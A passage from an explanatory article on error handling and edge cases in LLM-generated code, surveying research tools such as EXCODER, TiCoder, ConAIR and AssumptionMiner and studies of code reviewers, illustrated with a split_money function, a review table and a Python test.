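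The documentation prompts did worse than a plain prompt on the unit tests, although reviewers had approved 380 of 384 programs in the original study. According to Tao and colleagues, the documentation prompts produce code that rethrows the caught exception, while their tests usually require some recovery. Neither result shows that rethrowing or recovering is better in general. A phone app may be right to leave a label blank when it can't read some text, while a payment program should probably stop.

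CatchAll always writes a handler, even where the error should pass to the caller, so it can't make that choice. It also learns from what programmers did, good or bad. The sample pattern in its prompt catches a general `RuntimeException`, logs it and substitutes a default value, much like the price function above. Anyone using such a tool on code that handles money would need to check that the pattern suits the program.

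### Checks written to satisfy a test

A developer can also state the decision as a test. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EXCODER, a tool that takes a Java function and tests that require certain exceptions, then asks a model to add the missing checks. Before prompting the model, EXCODER searches the project's code for functions and variables that a check could use, and for how to create the required exception. It also runs the tests beforehand to find which lines they reach and which exceptions already occur.

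The researchers took 304 functions from 75 projects, removed the code that raised exceptions, and had five models restore it. GPT-5 Mini's first attempts passed all the developers' tests 82.7% of the time with a plain prompt and 95.0% of the time with EXCODER. For Qwen 2.5 Coder 32b, an open model, the rates were 73.4% and 85.9%.

About a quarter of Qwen's functions that passed the tests behaved differently from the developers' originals, both with EXCODER (65 of 263) and with the plain prompt (57 of 223). Two experienced Java programmers and Claude Opus 5 made the comparison. The extra information helped more functions pass, but those that passed were no more likely to match the originals. Of EXCODER's 65 mismatches, 41 were too lenient, accepting some inputs that the original rejected, and 8 were too strict.

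One lenient check comes from a Java library for the blogging site Tumblr. A video post can contain either an embed code, which points to a video elsewhere, or an uploaded file, but not both. The developer's test sets the embed code to "something", then adds a file and expects an error. At least three checks would pass that test:

| Embed code already set to | Reject the file if the code isn't null | Reject it if the code isn't null or empty | Reject it if the code isn't null, empty or blank |
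|---|---|---|---|
| `"something"` | error | error | error |
| `"  "` (only spaces) | error | error | accepted |
| `""` (empty) | error | accepted | accepted |
| null | accepted | accepted | accepted |

The original used the check in the second column, and the model wrote the one in the third. With the model's check, a post with an empty embed code and a file would reach Tumblr's server with both fields set. The model's interpretation is understandable because an empty code contains no video, but the developer had decided otherwise, and the one test didn't show that. A second test with an empty code would have ruled out both wrong checks. The tests for `split_money` try both 0 and -2 for the same reason.

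Letting the model repair its code after failed tests doesn't close this gap. With up to four rounds of repair, Qwen's pass rate on the developers' tests rose from 85.9% to 96.0%. When the researchers added automatically generated tests based on the original functions, the pass rate rose only from 75.7% to 79.0%.

### Telling an agent to program defensively

A simpler approach is to ask for careful handling in the agent's instructions. Mohsin and colleagues wrote eight sets of instructions for fixing bugs, including one called "defensive". Under that set, the agent first fixes the reported bug, then tries empty, missing, zero, oversized and malformed inputs. For each, it must decide whether to raise a specific error, return a documented value, force the input into range or do nothing. It puts the checks where data enters the program and confirms that valid inputs still work.

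This is sensible advice, but the experiment doesn't show whether it works. For 305 of 500 real bugs, at least one attempt across all eight sets succeeded, but the researchers don't give a separate figure for the defensive set. The combined figure also relies on the benchmark's hidden tests to pick out the successful attempts, and a developer wouldn't have those tests.

In another run, the agent had to review its own fix up to three times, going through a list of edge cases and rejecting any change that merely swallowed an exception or forced a value into range. It fixed 184 bugs, compared with 189 for an agent that made a single attempt without review. Between 78% and 85% of the reviews changed no code. The agent used a fairly small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, so a stronger one might do better.

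The defensive instructions allow forcing a value into range, but under the review instructions this counts as hiding a bug. Showing page 10 may help someone who asks for page 12 of a ten-page list, while changing a refund of -10 to 0 loses the customer money. Either approach can be right depending on the function, so each function needs its own rule instead of one general instruction.

### Signs of bad handling

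Most bad handling leaves visible traces, and a reader doesn't have to run the code to find them:

- **A handler for `Exception`, or for no named type, deep inside the program.** It will also catch spelling mistakes and other bugs.
- **A handler that returns 0, an empty text, an empty list or `None`.** The caller may be unable to distinguish this from a real result.
- **A log message followed by a normal return.** The log may help someone weeks later, but the calling code never sees it.
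- **A long block of code under one `try`.** It's unclear which operation the author expected to fail, and the handler probably doesn't suit them all.
- **A default without any handler.** `prices.get(item, 0)` makes an unknown item free, and `total or 0` turns a missing total into a legal one.
- **A quiet correction.** `max(n, 1)` invents a payer, and `abs(total_cents)` turns a refund into a charge.
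- **A new error that hides the old one.** In Python, `raise ... from None` leaves the original cause out of the error report.
- **A retry with no limit, or around a payment.** The program may hang or charge someone twice.
- **The same check in several functions.** The value probably needs one check where it enters the program.

Some of these are harmless in the right place. A default is fine if its value would be true. For example, `counts.get(word, 0)` is correct in a program that counts words, because a word that hasn't appeared yet has a count of zero.

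## Putting the cases and the proposed handling to a reviewer

A missing check is harder to notice than a silent fallback because it leaves no suspicious line in the code. A reviewer who does spot the gap still has to know what the function should do in that case. It may be easier to show the reviewer short examples, such as "with nobody to pay, the function returns an empty list", and ask whether each result is right.

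### How well reviewers spot a missing check

Many reviewers miss an edge case even when the rule is on the screen. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review five Java files. In one file, a comment stated that customers at levels 2 to 4 get a 10% discount, but the code below it checked only for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. Of the 106 reviewers, 52 reported the mistake. When the file came first, 34 of 56 found it, compared with 18 of 50 when it came last.

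A second file had a missing `break`, which made the program continue into the next branch and double a shipping cost. File order made no clear difference to whether participants found this bug (26 of 50 did when the file came first, 24 of 56 when it came last). Nearly three quarters of the participants said the position of the discount bug had not affected them, so reviewers are probably poor judges of when their attention has slipped.

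A missing check is harder to find when no comment states the rule. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave 146 people code for managing employees' vacations. One version accepted a quantity without checking its limits, so a user could gain by entering a negative number, which resembles the refund problem in `split_money`. The other version put the user's input straight into a database query, a textbook security hole that participants found much more easily. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again. Many who had missed it now found it, but 60 people still did not.

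Telling reviewers beforehand what to look for helps a great deal. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) found, in an experiment with 150 participants, that reviewers who were asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect the planted vulnerabilities. Adding a checklist brought no significant further improvement, whether or not it was tailored to those vulnerabilities. Both checklist groups were also asked to focus on security, so the experiment didn't test a checklist by itself. The vulnerabilities were also things the code did wrongly, such as using weak encryption, rather than checks it left out.

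Other evidence on checklists is mixed. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), reviewers found 35% of the defects with a checklist and 43% without one, a difference that could be due to chance. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey, reports that checklists help with complex reviews but may make simple ones worse. Maxion and Olszewski found stronger support for memory aids among people writing code. Perhaps people writing code use the list to think of cases, while reviewers of finished code tend only to tick off its items.

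Nobody seems to have tested the same reviewers on matched bugs, some with a missing check and some with an incorrect one. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that reviewers easily spot obvious errors in the changed lines but need a deep understanding of the codebase to recognise edge cases. That is plausible, though in the discount example everything the reviewer needed was within a few lines.

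### TiCoder: reviewing results instead of code

TiCoder, a research tool from Microsoft, asks the user about the results of particular calls. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, describe how it works:

1. The user describes a function. A model writes many candidate programs, along with many tests, each consisting of an input and an expected output.
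2. The tool runs every test on every program. It also makes new tests by replacing an expected output with what one of the programs actually returned.
3. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly and asks the user whether the test is right.
4. The user answers yes, no or undefined.
5. After a yes, the tool removes the programs that give a different result. After a no, it removes the programs that give the result shown. After "undefined", it removes nothing.
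6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 up to a set limit, then returns the remaining programs and the tests that the user approved.

To choose a test, the tool counts the programs that pass it and the programs that fail it, and divides the smaller number by the larger. Suppose ten versions of `split_money` receive the call `(10, 3)`, and six return `[4, 3, 3]` while four return `[3, 3, 4]`. A test that expects `[4, 3, 3]` scores 4/6, or 0.67, and either answer removes at least four programs. If all ten versions return `[3, 3, 3]` for `(9, 3)`, a test of that call scores 0, because the answer would not help to choose between them. (The method therefore shares the blind spot of ClarifyGPT, which also relies on disagreement among samples.)

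### What "undefined" can and can't express

The tool might ask whether the square root of −4 is −2 in a program that handles only real numbers. Answering "yes" would be false, and answering "no" would suggest that some other number is right. The reviewer can instead answer "undefined", which means that the input breaks the function's precondition, so no output is right or wrong. Without this option, the reviewer would have to invent a rule for such inputs, and the tool would discard programs that broke it.

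A question about an undefined input can still be wasted. In one exercise, the tool's highest-scoring test passed an empty list to a function that divides by the list's length. Of 80 programs, 8 returned the expected result, 11 returned something else and 61 crashed. The test scored 8/11, but the reference solution crashed too, so the answer was "undefined" and the tool removed none of the programs.

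For many invalid inputs, though, the function should raise an error, and a reviewer cannot say so with any of the three answers. Every TiCoder test specifies an ordinary output. When TiCoder scores a test, it also excludes programs that raise an exception, on the assumption that the input was invalid. Of the ten invented versions in the earlier section, six return an empty list for `split_money(10, 0)`, three raise a `ValueError` and one crashes with a `ZeroDivisionError`. A test that specifies the empty list would have six passes and no counted failures, so it would score 0/6 and rank last, although it is one of the most useful questions to put to the reviewer.

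If the question did come up, answering "no" would remove the six versions that return an empty list but leave both the deliberate `ValueError` and the accidental crash. A tool for reviewing edge cases would need to treat an exception as a possible result and offer "it should stop with an error" as a fourth answer.

### How well it works with a perfect user, and with people

Lahiri and colleagues first tested TiCoder without human users. They ran it with OpenAI's Codex model on two sets of short Python exercises and used each exercise's reference solution to answer the tool's questions. The table shows how often the tool's top-ranked program was correct.

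| | No questions | One question | Five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 48.2% | 70.7% | 85.9% |
| MBPP, tests in random order | 48.2% | 63.2% | 71.9% |
| HumanEval | 30.5% | 55.3% | 84.5% |
| HumanEval, tests in random order | 30.5% | 48.4% | 57.8% |

Choosing the tests carefully mattered more as the number of questions grew. After five questions, it added 14 points on MBPP and 27 on HumanEval. The answers came from a reference solution, so these figures are an upper limit for real users, who may misread a question or get tired.

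Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, then tried the method on 15 programmers. Each task came with five generated programs, and participants had to say which one was correct, or that none was. Everyone did three tasks, each with a different assistant:

- The ordinary assistant showed all five programs and no tests.
- The pass/fail assistant first showed two tests, with inputs and outputs, and asked whether each was right.
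- The output assistant showed only the inputs and asked the participant for the outputs.

The last two removed any program that contradicted the answers before showing the rest.

| | Ordinary | Pass/fail | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the code correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Mental load (0 to 100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Average time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

Participants judged the code correctly about twice as often with the pass/fail assistant as with the ordinary one. The improvement with the output assistant was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in time. Both assistants reduced the mental load participants reported.

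One task shows why the two variants differed. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0, and the test input was `[1, 2, 4, 6]`, so the right answer was 0. Everyone who was shown the answer 0 agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3, apparently because they looked for a gap inside the list. A wrong answer makes the tool discard every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential to let users skip a question.

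If the user never makes mistakes, asking them to supply the output works better than asking them to judge one. In simulations with GPT-4-32k on MBPP, one question raised the share of correct programs from 67.1% to 84.8% when the user supplied the output, and to 81.6% when the user only judged it. The exact output rules out more programs than a "no" does. With real users, the extra mistakes they made when supplying outputs seem to have outweighed this advantage, although 15 participants are too few to be sure.

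The tests also made the remaining choice easier, because a participant who answered them correctly had three or four programs left to judge instead of five. The gain therefore doesn't come only from understanding the code better. All the tasks were short exercises, and participants could not edit the programs.

### Correcting tests instead of writing code

*CONAIR* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that has users check tests that are probably wrong. A model writes programs and tests, and the tool picks the test that the most programs fail. The user checks that test's expected output and corrects it if necessary. The model then repairs the programs to match, and the cycle repeats until one program passes every test. In simulations, this took about four and a half rounds on average.

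In one exercise, every program in the largest group of matching programs was wrong, as were most of the tests they passed. Correcting just one expected result, from 23 to 81, was enough to rank the correct programs first.

In a trial with six PhD students and 20 exercises, Dong and colleagues compared three ways of working:

| Task | Correct programs | Time compared with writing the code | Difficulty (1 to 5) |
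|---|---|---|---|
| write the function | 90% | 100% | 2.55 |
| check and fix generated code | 80% | 65% | 2.10 |
| correct tests with ConAIR | 90% | 50% | 1.65 |

Correcting tests took half as long as writing the function and produced the same share of correct programs. Participants did slightly worse when they had to find the bugs in generated code, though the difference was only two programs out of 20. The time savings were statistically significant, but the study involved six students working on textbook exercises, so it is weak evidence about reviewers in a company.

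When a second model, OpenAI's o1, answered the questions, it made more mistakes on the benchmark with vaguer descriptions. Its outputs were wrong 8.6% of the time on HumanEval, whose descriptions are fairly complete, and 48.3% of the time on MBPP, where many are vague. One MBPP task is to find "the maximum aggregate from the list of tuples", which even the human participants found hard to interpret.

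### Showing the model's assumptions

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026), a more recent tool, shows the reviewer a list of choices instead of tests. A model reads the request and the generated code, then lists every decision the request didn't require, with at least one alternative for each. The reviewer sees each decision as a card coloured by severity and can confirm it or choose an alternative. The tool then rewrites only the lines that depend on that decision.

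Asked to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target, GPT-4o wrote seven lines of code that contained four such decisions, including returning an empty list if no pair exists. Wu counted an average of 3.8 decisions per task across 180 tasks. About 86% of the tasks involved at least one decision about checking inputs, and 81% involved one about how to signal failure.

The best combination of open models scored 0.82 out of 1 for noticing the right kinds of decision, but only 0.66 when the description had to match the actual decision. GPT-4o wrote the reference list, and people checked only 30 of the tasks, so the scores don't reflect decisions that everyone overlooked. Choices about input checks were especially easy to miss, making up 30% of the list but 49% of what one of the stronger open models left out.

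The models also listed decisions that the code did not contain. One listed a one-hour expiry for login tokens, but the program had no expiry. After a revision, 17% of the programs were no longer valid Python, often because a change to one decision broke the code for another. Wu reports no trial with reviewers, and no published experiment yet seems to test whether such cards or a list of edge cases help people make better decisions.

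### Where this line of work stands

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) places TiCoder in a larger research programme that aims to turn informal requests into statements a computer can check. These statements range from tests, which are the simplest, through conditions the program checks while it runs and logical rules a verifier can prove for every input, to specifications in specialised languages that are complete enough to generate the program.

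Lahiri thinks the main obstacle is checking the specification itself, because only the user knows whether it is right. In one of his examples, a specification for finding the elements shared by two lists required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", yet a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. An automated check found the omission by altering correct outputs and testing whether the specification rejected them.

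A reviewer can do the same with the rules for `split_money`. The correct result for `(10, 3)` is `[4, 3, 3]`. Changing it to `[3, 3, 3]` breaks the rule about the total, and changing it to `[3, 4, 3]` breaks the rule about order. If a wrong result broke no rule, a rule would be missing. This check works for valid inputs, but it won't reveal that nobody has thought about refunds.

Lahiri says the evidence comes mainly from benchmark problems. The open problems he lists include extending the methods to real systems, deciding which questions are worth a user's time, and designing better ways to ask them. He describes the 15 participants in the TiCoder study as professional developers, but the study's table lists six from industry and nine from academia.

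### What can go wrong in the review

The reviewer may approve a plausible proposal without thinking about it. In the TiCoder study, everyone agreed with the correct answer, 0, but Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might not have caught a wrong answer of 3. On another task, both tests shown were wrong, and every participant with the pass/fail assistant rejected them. One test treated "Hello_world" as two lowercase words, which the request clearly ruled out. A proposal such as "Return an empty list if there is nobody to pay" contradicts nothing in a one-line request, so a reviewer has less reason to object.

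A long list makes this worse. At Wu's average of 3.8 decisions per function, a project with 50 functions would produce 190 cards, and the PROBE audits described earlier reported about twice as many possible bugs per project. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) lists decision fatigue among the causes of slower and poorer reviews. A reviewer who approves row after row may be doing so without considering each case.

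The reviewer may also assume that the list is complete. Fregnan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a comment about one bug reminded reviewers to look for similar ones and did not make them overlook other kinds. This is somewhat reassuring, but those reviewers were still reading the code. Someone who sees only a table has no other chance to notice a missing case, and a neat table could make them as overconfident as the people who wrote no specification in Onagh and Nayebi's experiment.

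Finally, the reviewer may not know the answer, as with the question about refunds. If the form offers only yes and no, the reviewer will probably guess, and the guess will look like an approved decision.

### A review table for `split_money`

The table below is for the original draft, and its last column shows an imagined reviewer's decisions. The reviewer can answer "yes", "no" (with the right result), "undefined" (callers must not do this) or "don't know" (with the name of someone to ask).

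| Input | Current behaviour | Proposed handling | Reason | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a negative total, `(-10, 3)` | returns `[-3, -3, -4]` | stop with a `ValueError` if other code handles refunds | people don't get back what they paid | don't know, ask accounts |
| nobody to pay, `(10, 0)` | returns `[]` | stop with a `ValueError` | ten cents disappear without an error | yes |
| part of a cent, `(10.5, 3)` | returns `[4.0, 4.0, 3.0]` | stop with a `TypeError` | the parts add up to 11 | yes |
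| an uneven split, `(10, 3)` | returns `[4, 3, 3]` | keep | the first person always pays the extra cent | yes |

Whoever prepares the table should fill in the second column by running the function, because a model's description of the code may be wrong, as the invented expiry time shows. The reviewer can then judge a real result without reading code or working out the output.

The table orders the cases by how much harm a wrong decision could do and how much the decision depends on knowledge of the business. Refunds come first on both counts. The extra cent comes last because the amount is tiny and the present behaviour is acceptable. Fregnan and colleagues' result is a good reason to put the most important case first, when the reviewer is freshest, although they tested the order of files rather than table rows.

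For the refund row, it would be safer to ask the reviewer whether refunds go through this function before showing a proposal, because they might accept a recommended error without checking. The other rows can show a proposal from the start, since their reasons are visible in the results.

The table leaves out cases that need no decision. A total of zero and a total of two cents for three people already give the right results. Negative numbers of people, such as −2, fall under the same rule as zero people, and 2.5 people or a missing total already cause an error. One line below the table should list these cases as checked, followed by an open question such as "What else could callers pass in?" The reviewer can then see what the table covers and that the list may be incomplete.

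### Keeping each decision

A decision that exists only in a review comment is easy to lose, so each one should become a rule in the specification and, where it requires a particular result, a test. The rule and tests for zero recipients already exist from the earlier sections. The decision about fractions of a cent is new, because rule 9 made no promise about them:

> Rule 10: if `total_cents` is not an integer, the function must raise `TypeError`. This rule takes priority over rules 7 and 8.

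Rule 9 then covers only the number of people. The second sentence of rule 10 is necessary because `(10.5, 0)` would otherwise have to raise both a `TypeError` and a `ValueError`. The new rule needs one test:

```python
def test_part_of_a_cent():
    # Rule 10. Approved in review: parts of 10.5 added up to 11.
    with pytest.raises(TypeError):
        split_money(10.5, 3)
```

The original draft fails this test, and the version in the previous section passes it. The comment records the reason, so a person or agent who later finds the test inconvenient can see what it protects. Wu compares lists of assumptions to architectural decision records, short documents in which software designers note their choices, their reasons, and the alternatives. For a small function, a rule number and one line of explanation are enough.

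If the reviewer answers "undefined", the decision becomes a precondition in the function's description and needs no test.

Rule 8 and its two tests are provisional until the accounts department answers the refund question, and someone should mark them that way.

Later reviewers can start with these tests. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes a controlled experiment in which people who read the tests before the code found as many defects in the code as the other participants did, and more defects in the tests.
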